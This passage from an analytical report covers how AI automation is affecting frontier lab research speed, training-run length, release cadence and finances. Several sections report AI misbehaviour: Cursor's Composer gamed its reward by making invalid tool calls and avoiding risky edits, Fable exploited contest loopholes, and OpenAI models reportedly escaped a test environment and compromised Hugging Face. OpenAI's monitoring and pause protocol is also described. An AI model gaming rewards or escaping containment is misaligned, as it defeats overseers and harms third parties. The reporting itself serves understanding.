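A better experiment, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), followed at the end of November. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Comparing two models directly measures what the newer one adds, and nobody has to work without AI. But this was one task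 with a clear score, so the gain in a researcher's total output is probably smaller.

### Productivity gained per point of capability

For the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research effort by about 15%. To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added

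4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This match is rough because Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain is spread over more points, so each point adds less than 9%.

The October polls can be used to check whether each point now adds more. Going from four times to 12 times is another threefold gain, which would exceed 15% a point only if Anthropic's models had gained about seven points or fewer. The public index is little help because the staff were judging an internal model, but METR's chart of internal scores allows a rough estimate. On dprkay's reading of the chart, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year, or about 17 points in the seven months between the polls. Each point would then have added about 7%. Even at the company's earlier pace of about 15 points a year, the models would have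 gained about nine points, and each would have added 13%.

These figures are for labour, but the threshold is for research effort, which also includes experiment compute. If labour has a weight of one-third, a threefold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44. The table converts all three estimates using two possible weights.

| Reported gain in labour | ECI points | Labour gain per point | Research effort per point, weight of one-third | Research effort per point, weight of 0.55 |
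|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 4 times | 16 | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| From 4 to 12 times, at the recent pace | 17 | 7% | 2% | 4% |
| From 4 to 12 times, at the earlier pace | 9 | 13% | 4% | 7% |

All the figures for research effort are below 15%, and even below 8%, the lowest threshold that the published range of efficiency growth implies. If these figures are about right, Anthropic's present acceleration depends partly on adding staff and chips, and would fade if the company stopped adding them. The staff's own answers are the most generous measure available, so correcting them for overconfidence would lower the figures further.

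The calculation could still miss some of AI's contribution. A question about how much more people produce may leave out research that agents do without them. A model with better judgment can also choose more useful experiments, which gets more research out of the same chips but doesn't count as extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. The polls don't show this rise, but there are only two of them and the gap in scores is a guess, so they could easily miss it.

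In METR's pilot, an overall gain of 1.8 times would meet the 15% threshold only if Fable 5 scored at most about four points above Opus 4.6. The gap is probably larger, because Fable 5 belongs to the more capable family that began with Mythos Preview. Repeating the experiment with each new model, on a wider range of tasks, would give a much better estimate of the gain per point than any survey.

### Tests of agents on research tasks

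Tests of agents working alone avoid the problem of self-reports, and they show clear gains from each generation on well-defined problems. In METR's July test of speeding up the training of a small language model, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains turned out to be noise when METR reran their final programs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

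METR summarises such results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000, which is small compared with what people have spent on the same problem. METR also thought the program's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes. But the horizon measures agents working alone, and people working with agents could do much better.

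Newer models have also begun to find different kinds of improvement. The goal of a similar contest is to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor changes, especially shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. Fable was also the best at specification gaming, or exploiting loopholes in the rules to raise a score, so a human reviewer needs to check that an improvement is real.

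On 9 November, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on another training-speed contest and on information from Anthropic. It thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

METR's wider update later that month supports the same conclusion. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and found that some model abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

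Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success takes a long time to become clear, as with choosing a research direction.

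Even in programming, work can pass an automatic check without being useful. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step suggests that models' judgement is improving, but from a low base. Mythos Preview made the better choice in 64% of cases where the researcher had gone wrong. There were only 129 such cases, so chance alone could move that figure by about eight points either way. Models scored only about 20% when the researcher had chosen well. If the two situations were equally common, a model with these scores would make the better choice about 42% of the time. It could still be useful as a second opinion if someone can tell which of its suggestions to follow before seeing how the work turns out.

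Longer projects require many such choices in a row. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers clearly rejected both resulting papers. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable research, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs and had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working. They also managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, but faster coding won't fix these weaknesses.

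## Whether separate model generations and releases would disappear

Even if agents did research day and night, a lab's customers could still wait months for a better model, because a large training run can't use most of what the agents discover after it starts. The gap between generations therefore depends partly on how long these runs should last.

### The best length for a training run

A lab that wants the best possible model by a certain date has to choose when to start training. Starting later lets it use better methods but leaves less time to train.

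Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. Let g be the rate at which the effective compute from a month of training grows. A run of length L has to start L before the deadline, when a month of training was worth less by a factor of e^(−gL). The run's total effective compute is therefore proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of the efficiency of training methods. A longer run loses more by using older methods than it gains from the extra training time. When methods become three times as efficient each year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1 a year, and the best length is about 11 months.

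| Yearly growth in effective compute per month of training | Best run length | Best length if g doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10.9 months | 5.5 months |
| Tenfold | 5.2 months | 2.6 months |

The tenfold figure is roughly how fast effective training compute has been growing, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. That growth comes from more and better chips as well as better methods, so the figure applies only if a lab can't add chips during a run. Epoch AI thinks labs can add them with some engineering work, which makes the threefold row the better guide. Epoch AI also accounts for the falling price of computation, which gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

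Real training runs are often much shorter than the ideal 11 months. Forethought put a typical frontier run at about three months in early 2025. If effective compute grows threefold a year, a six-month run gets 86% of the effective compute of an 11-month run, and a three-month run gets 57%. At 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, the six-month run loses about one point and the three-month run just under four. A lab may accept that loss to release a model before a rival does.

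*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the formula with the lengths of past runs. The lengths were consistent with every version of the limit except the shortest, but the data did not support the idea that labs choose run lengths this way. A reply to the post defends a limit of about a year, but agrees that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by waiting.

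In the formula, g × L is always 1 at the best run length, so methods improve by a factor of e, about 2.7, during each run. A lab that trained such runs one after another would gain about 6.5 ECI points per generation, whether people or agents did the research. Faster research would bring each generation sooner but wouldn't shrink this gain.

Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit on run length around May 2027. If agents doubled the rate at which methods improve, and chips improved as before, the limit would fall to about 4.8 months. Labs might then have to shorten their runs.

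### Whether retraining blocks rapid progress

Training could become the slow step if research speeds up but training runs don't get shorter. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) tentatively concludes that once AI does all of a lab's research, retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress but not prevent it.

Forethought's best guess is that such a lab would have to double the efficiency of its software about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the lab must also halve its training time. It can do that with a sixth doubling, by training an equally capable model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute. Acceleration then takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer. Retraining has a larger effect in extreme cases, such as when one doubling would have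 been enough without it and the lab now needs two.

In this calculation, labs shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also simulated a lab that automates its research suddenly, while a run still takes 100 days and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Capabilities in the simulation went to infinity in about 5 months when discoveries took effect immediately, and in about 16 months when they required retraining. If the first run took 30 days instead of 100, retraining only doubled the time.

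The simulated lab spends half its compute on continually adding better training to its existing model, rather than starting from nothing each time. A lab that had to discard its old model with every redesign would probably be slower. But the most important factor is whether labs have already shortened their training runs by the time agents take over the research.

### Carrying a trained model forward

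Model generations would start to become less distinct if a lab could add each discovery to its existing model. Post-training already allows this for better data and new tasks. But a new network design usually means training a new model from scratch, because a trained model's weights only work in the design they were trained in.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has gained a lot from reusing models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company built this coding model by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the pretrained model behind Composer 1. This later training used more compute than the pretraining. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 is substantially better than Composer 2.

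Even so, Cursor was already training another model with SpaceXAI when it launched Composer 2.5. Reusing a base model postpones the next one, but a lab whose agents keep finding better network designs will have a growing reason to train a new one.

### Learning from live use

Cursor also trains its models on how customers react to them. Its autocomplete model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward they used in 2025. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

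0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore teaches the model to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

This method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can make the next. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The finished model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing them fewer bad ones.

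By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if nothing important has got worse. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

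Composer also learned to earn reward without helping users. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

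Cursor noticed both problems, but a lab that updates a model several times a day has little time to catch such habits before they reach customers. They may also be harder to spot in work that is harder to check than code.

Better agents could make this kind of learning slower. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects users to return only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. Some feedback will arrive too late for a five-hour update, such as when an insurer discovers a bad decision months later.

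Short cycles may also run out of things to improve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Forethought compares feedback loops that take from seconds to decades. An agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but if the underlying model never changes, the gains will probably soon stop. A better pretraining method takes months to produce results, but it can raise the limit on what all the faster loops can achieve. Live updates could similarly make small improvements to each model generation until the next one arrives.

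More radically, models might keep learning after release, with each copy learning its customer's work as a new employee would. Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, but it would still produce them with its own training system. If every copy learned separately, version numbers would mean much less, because two customers who bought the same model would soon have different ones. The lab would also have to keep new learning from damaging old abilities, and a safety test on one copy would be weaker evidence about the others.

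### Why customers want fixed versions

Even Cursor, which described its five-hour updates in March 2026, still numbers its models. It released Composer 2 that same month, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* treats the later Composer 2.5 as a distinct product with its own benchmark scores.

A business that builds software on a model needs the model to keep behaving as it did in testing. Suppose an update makes a model better at reading invoices but causes it to write dates differently in one case out of fifty. The average customer benefits, but a company whose accounting software expects the old date format has to find and fix the errors. If the model changes every five hours, the company may not be able to tell which version caused them.

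In practice, model changes can be more abrupt. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests that change the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of its automation service that any workflow still calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail when Anthropic retired those models in June 2026.

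Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and advises customers to test the replacement well in advance. It schedules its recent models to retire no earlier than a year after launch. In autumn 2026 it listed 15 active models, the oldest from October 2025. Keeping so many versions available costs money, and costs more if releases come faster.

A lab could satisfy both kinds of customer by updating the model in its own app every day and letting businesses choose a fixed copy and move to a newer one when they were ready. Businesses would then still get improvements in separate steps, even though app users got them continuously.

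### Safety tests and models held back

Cursor's tests fit into a five-hour cycle because they mostly check whether a coding model has got worse at coding. A lab may need weeks of work by specialists to find out whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack or would try to escape its test environment. If training continues in the meantime, the specialists' results describe a model that the lab has already replaced. The lab can release small changes between periodic full tests, but someone still has to decide how large a change requires a new full test.

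Labs also hold back models that are otherwise ready. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, citing its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. About two months later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass queries on some sensitive topics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was then unavailable for a time, and Smol AI reports that Anthropic relaunched it with updated safeguards.

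Holding a model back can turn steady internal progress into a jump for customers. If a lab's internal model improves by two ECI points a month and the lab delays a release by three months, customers get an extra six points at once.

OpenAI went further and interrupted training. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped a controlled environment during testing in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

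A second problem appeared on 7 August, when Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, showed early signs of critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale.

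The delay to Astra was short. On 5 September Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote as though Astra's general release had already happened. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that the model had made the team so much more productive that it brought some plans forward by six months. OpenAI was therefore benefiting from the model while its customers waited for it.

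The changes OpenAI made afterwards suggest how a lab could supervise constant training. For its more capable models, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers.

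These checks don't depend on a finished model, so they would suit a lab without clear generations better than one large test at the end would. They would still interrupt improvement whenever they revealed a serious problem. A lab that trusts a model inside a closely monitored research environment may also have good reason not to sell it to everyone yet.

### Testing for faster releases

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, proposed using the pace of releases to test whether AI can improve itself. He argued that even very limited self-improvement should lead labs to release models and products more often, and he thought this was already happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other labs (Mollick, 2026).

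The site endoflife.date, which tracks how long companies support their software, lists a release date for every Claude model. For recent models, these dates fall exactly a year before the earliest retirement dates on Anthropic's own page. The counts below exclude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never made generally available.

| What counts as a release | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 November |
|---|---|---|---|
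| Any Claude model | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| A new best model on general sale | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| A new whole-number generation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By one count, Anthropic's releases have more than doubled in a year, but the time between generations has changed little. Claude 4 came about 15 months after Claude 3, and Claude 5 about 13 months after Claude 4.

The middle row is closest to what Mollick had in mind, but deciding which models to count requires judgement. The row leaves out Claude Opus 5, which, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Including it raises the 2026 figure from six to seven. Ending each year on 9 November instead also changes the row, from 3, 5 and 6 to 4, 4 and 7, which shifts the speedup from mostly in 2025 to entirely in 2026.

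Bloggers who have counted releases disagree for similar reasons. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts six major Anthropic releases in the year to June 2026, or one every two months. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) puts the average gap at 29 days for roughly the first half of 2026. Both also show OpenAI releasing models faster, but their counts are weak evidence because they depend so much on what is included. SwiftAlerts also shows a burst of Google releases in spring 2026, which makes Mollick's contrast with other labs less clear.

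Release dates can be misleading about how long a model took to make. Fable 5 came out only 12 days after Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had been sharing a model of Fable's class with selected organisations since April. The short gap reflects when the company felt ready to sell the model.

Competition also affects release dates. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A week later, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came out a day apart. Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026) describes the two companies as racing each other, mostly with mid-range and cheaper models. Opus 5.5, for example, cost 40% less to run than Opus 5 and matched Fable 5.1 on most work. Such a model benefits customers, but it adds to the number of releases without advancing the frontier much.

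### Gain per year and gain per release

A lab can double its releases without improving its models any faster. If the normal pace is about 14 ECI points a year, as it has recently been at the frontier, four hypothetical labs might look like this:

| Points gained per year | Releases per year | Points per release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 8 | 1.75 |
| 28 | 4 | 7 |
| 28 | 8 | 3.5 |

Only the gain per year shows which labs have sped up. The lab in the second row releases models twice as often as the lab in the first, but its customers are no better off at the end of the year than the first lab's customers. The lab in the third row improves twice as fast as the first but would fail Mollick's test. Gain per release can also mislead, since it is the same for the first and fourth labs.

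Anthropic seems to be both improving its models faster and releasing them more often. dprkay estimates that the gain on the company's internal index has risen from about 15 points a year to about 29. If the number of new best models rose from four a year to seven, the gain per release rose from about 3.8 points to 4.1. If it rose from five to six, the gain per release rose from about 3 points to 4.8. In either case, Anthropic doesn't seem to be dividing the same amount of progress into smaller releases.

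This comparison is rough because the internal index includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Small gains are also hard to measure. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September and had revised it to 169 by November. That three-point revision is larger than the gain per release of the lab in the second row.

Anthropic's record fits Mollick's prediction, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change. SwiftAlerts points out that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often could have produced the same record. Part of the change may also be a one-time switch. Segreto argues that labs used to save their improvements for a yearly flagship and now release them in smaller pieces.

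Forethought suggests requiring labs to report how long each feedback loop takes, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. This would be a more useful measure than release dates, which also depend on safety reviews, marketing and rivals' moves. If a lab reported that its discoveries were reaching its research agents within days, improvement would be close to continuous inside the company, even if customers still got a new model only every two months.

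## What faster succession does to a lab's costs

A lab pays for a new model before the model earns anything. If models replace one another faster, each has less time to earn that money back, so it has to cost less or earn more per month. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed in October, contains the most detailed public accounts of a frontier lab.

### Anthropic's accounts

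Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the prospectus. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The table combines Parekh's figures with those from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

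| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Cost of serving paying customers | about 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Compute for all purposes | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.69 |

The second and third rows overlap, since serving customers takes compute.

Anthropic spent about 88 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in early 2025 and about 15 cents a year later. The later figure is consistent with Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Selling access to an existing model is therefore very profitable, and most of the company's costs come from things other than serving customers.

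The largest cost is research, which Kahn puts at $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Kahn describes all of it as computing and infrastructure, but Anthropic's whole compute bill was $8.9 billion, so the figure must include other costs, such as researchers' pay. At most $2.4 billion of the compute bill went to serving paying customers, so at least $6.5 billion, or nearly three-quarters, went to research, free users and other purposes.

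Anthropic's spending on compute fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Tully's figures imply a little under $1.50 in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters it disclosed. But Rijo reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and links it to $5 billion of short-term compute.

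The loss that made headlines was much bigger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing notes and similar instruments as Anthropic's value rose, which used no cash. The company's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

Less is known about OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites accounts for 2025 that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 of cost per dollar of revenue. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's annualized costs were almost the same as OpenAI's 2025 costs, but its annualized revenue was about two and a half times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

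### Each model as a business

Dario Amodei argues that a lab can lose money even when each of its models is profitable. On the *Cheeky Pint* podcast in 2025, he gave a simplified example in which each model earns twice what it cost to train, and each new model costs ten times as much to train as the last.

| Year | Earned by the existing model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
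| 2023 | $0 | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's loss grows every year, although the 2023 and 2024 models each earned twice what they cost. It could become profitable even if costs kept growing. If a model earns twice its cost, the company breaks even when the next one costs twice as much, and makes money when it costs less.

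This is a good explanation of why a growing lab can lose money without having a bad business, but it depends on what counts as a model's cost. Suppose a final training run costs $300 million, the research behind the model costs another $2.7 billion, and the model earns $2 billion. The model has earned almost seven times the cost of its training run, but it has lost $1 billion once the research is included. The press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus give no costs or earnings for individual models, so outsiders can't check the claim against real models.

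A model's earnings are also hard to measure. If a lab releases a successor and revenue continues at $500 million a month, model-by-model accounting would credit all of it to the successor, even though many customers might have kept paying for the old model. The successor's contribution is the lab's revenue with it minus what the lab would have earned without it, after accounting for any customers the lab would have lost to rivals.

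### When the next model arrives early

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and brings in $500 million a month after the cost of serving customers. It pays for itself in six months. If the lab replaces it after four months, the model has earned $2 billion, or two-thirds of its cost.

The next table shows what this does over a year, and what would have to change for the faster schedule to break even.

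| Lab replaces its model every | Cost per model | Monthly earnings after serving costs | Development cost per year | Left over per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $3 billion | $500 million | $6 billion | $0 |
| 4 months | $3 billion | $500 million | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
| 4 months | $2 billion | $500 million | $6 billion | $0 |
| 4 months | $3 billion | $750 million | $9 billion | $0 |
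| 1 month | $500 million | $500 million | $6 billion | $0 |

Each model has to cost a third less or earn 50% more. The old model could also keep earning after it is replaced, since labs keep older versions available for about a year. To recover the missing $1 billion, it would need to earn another $250 million a month for four months from customers who wouldn't otherwise have bought the new model.

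The second row is too pessimistic if much of the cost is research that goes on all year. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

Suppose, then, that the final run costs $300 million of the $3 billion. A lab that makes two models a year spends $5.4 billion on research and $600 million on final runs. If it divides the same research among three models, it pays for one more run, and its yearly cost rises from $6 billion to $6.3 billion. It falls short by $300 million instead of $3 billion. But each model contains only two-thirds as much new research, so customers may be less willing to pay for it.

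Doing more research for each release is therefore expensive, but releasing more often is fairly cheap, up to a point. Twelve full training runs a year would cost $3.6 billion and leave the lab $3 billion short again. Monthly releases make sense only if the runs are much smaller or the lab keeps training the model it already has, as Cursor does.

### Research as a running expense

In the last row of the table, the lab spends $500 million a month on development and earns $500 million a month. It then hardly matters which month's spending produced which month's improvement. If agents change the model every day, the lab can't tell what today's version cost or when it paid for itself. It can only check whether its earnings cover its spending.

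American accounting rules already require companies to book most research spending as an expense when it happens. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left after paying to serve its customers, or 1.4 times the $9.7 billion it spent on research. After about $4.9 billion in sales, administration and other costs, it made a small loss.

When a lab develops models one at a time, each is an investment, and the lab funds the next one if it expects the model to earn back its cost. If improvement becomes continuous, development becomes a running expense, and the lab has to consider how quickly its earnings would shrink if it stopped.

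Suppose a lab earns $500 million a month before research spending, and that without further research this would fall by 10% each month as customers moved to better models elsewhere. The lab could stop its research and collect about $5 billion in total. Or it could spend $300 million a month on research to keep its customers, and make $200 million a month for as long as that works. After about two years, it would have made more by continuing the research.

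If rivals improve faster and the loss becomes 20% a month, stopping research brings in only $2.5 billion. The lab then has even more reason to continue, although its research earns no more than before.

A lab may also be unable to cut this expense if it has already promised to spend the money. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments for future compute differ because they count different contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, estimates $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn adds chip leases and gets as much as $750 billion, while Parekh and Mowshowitz both put the total at roughly $800 billion.

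Tully counts $630 billion in contracts and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. That would cover almost 20 years of compute at the rate Anthropic spent in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years, but others are much shorter. The largest that Parekh lists is about $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's chips, supplied through Broadcom. Spread evenly, those leases alone would cost $32 billion a year, more than Anthropic's total compute bill of about $22 billion a year at the second-quarter rate.

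Customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. The company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to spending a minimum amount over several years.

Once these contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for the chips, an extra training run adds little to its bills. But the run uses chips that could have served customers or tested ideas. Faster succession therefore costs almost nothing when the lab has spare chips, but it means lost sales when customers are waiting for capacity.

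### What agents add to the research bill

In OpenAI's September figures, the median researcher used about $600 of inference a day. Over 250 working days, that is $150,000 a year, around the salary of an ordinary American software engineer and well below what frontier labs pay researchers. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, puts the upper end of individual use at $2.5 million a year, and Udinmwen reports that by November top researchers were using as much as $23,000 a day.

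Several measures show the same rapid growth:

- The typical OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, as Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. That is a doubling about every five weeks.
- The value of researchers' agent use has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.
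- The hundredfold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute works out at a doubling in slightly less than a month.

This growth can't continue for long. If $600 a day per researcher doubled every month, it would reach about $2.5 million a day within a year. The share of compute has a firmer limit of 100%.

The dollar figures also overstate what OpenAI pays. Emberson values agent use at API prices, the prices outside customers pay. If OpenAI's serving costs were as low as Anthropic's 15 cents per dollar of revenue, $600 of inference would cost it about $90. The full $600 is the better measure only when OpenAI is short of chips and could have sold those tokens to customers.

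Tunguz, a venture capitalist, compares this inference to heavy tooling in a factory that runs several shifts. Agents run for 3.1 workdays per human workday, so OpenAI now pays for much of its research "workforce" by the hour. A lab can double its number of agents within a day and halve it the next, which it can't do with staff.

Automation could make research labour cheaper without reducing its share of the budget. Suppose a lab spends $4 billion on labour and $4 billion on experiments, and both matter equally to its results, as in the formula Cotra uses. Agents then cut the price of labour to a quarter of what it was. The lab can get the same results from $2 billion of labour and $2 billion of experiments, which halves its research costs. Or it can keep spending $8 billion and get twice the results. In both cases the best plan still splits the money evenly, because cheaper labour makes it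 worth trying more ideas, and testing them requires computing power.

The split would change if labour and experiments combined differently, with more of the money going to agents if they could easily replace experiments and more to experiments if they couldn't. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that inference becomes less valuable if it grows much faster than the human labour it depends on. A tenfold rise in a lab's spending on agents could therefore mean that agents have become very useful, or that the lab is buying a lot of work nobody has time to check.

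### Cheaper progress or a more expensive race

Automated research could lower what a lab pays to reach a given ability, or what it pays for each further improvement at the frontier. OpenAI expects the first, writing that automated research "can bring down the cost of advanced intelligence". A lab that only wants to match last year's best model would benefit directly. But a frontier lab has to keep paying for the next improvement, which can become more expensive even as older abilities get cheaper.

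A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's compute spending per point of model improvement has risen. Its compute for purposes other than serving paying customers cost about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026. dprkay's figures put improvement at about 15 index points a year in the earlier period and 29 in the later one, so the compute cost of each point rose from about $175 million to about $450 million.

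The calculation includes compute for free users and leaves out researchers' pay. Some of each period's spending also went into later models. But the rise is probably too large for these problems to explain all of it.

Automation may have helped even though the cost per point rose, because points on the index tend to get more expensive as models improve. If Anthropic had spent the same $6.5 billion and its models had kept improving at their old pace, each point would have cost about $870 million, twice the actual cost. That difference can't all be attributed to automation, however, because the extra compute may itself have raised the pace, as Tadepalli argues.

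Anthropic's figures thus look more like the same competition at higher spending, with automation increasing the progress each dollar buys. If agents halve the cost of an advance from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, a lab can make one advance and save the other $1.5 billion, or make two for the same money. As long as its rivals make two, a lab that saves the money will fall behind.

Anthropic's contracts also limit how much it could save. It has to pay for most of the compute under contract whether or not its research needs it. If agents made experiments far more efficient, the company could sell the spare capacity to customers or do more research, but its compute bill wouldn't fall much for years.

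## Whether faster improvement brings more revenue

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. To pay for this, the company needs its revenue to keep growing or investors to keep supplying money. Better models should help with both, but how much also depends on what rivals charge and whether Anthropic has enough chips to serve all its customers.

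### From a better model to income

A better model raises revenue if customers give it new kinds of work, use it more for the work it already does, or pay more for each use.

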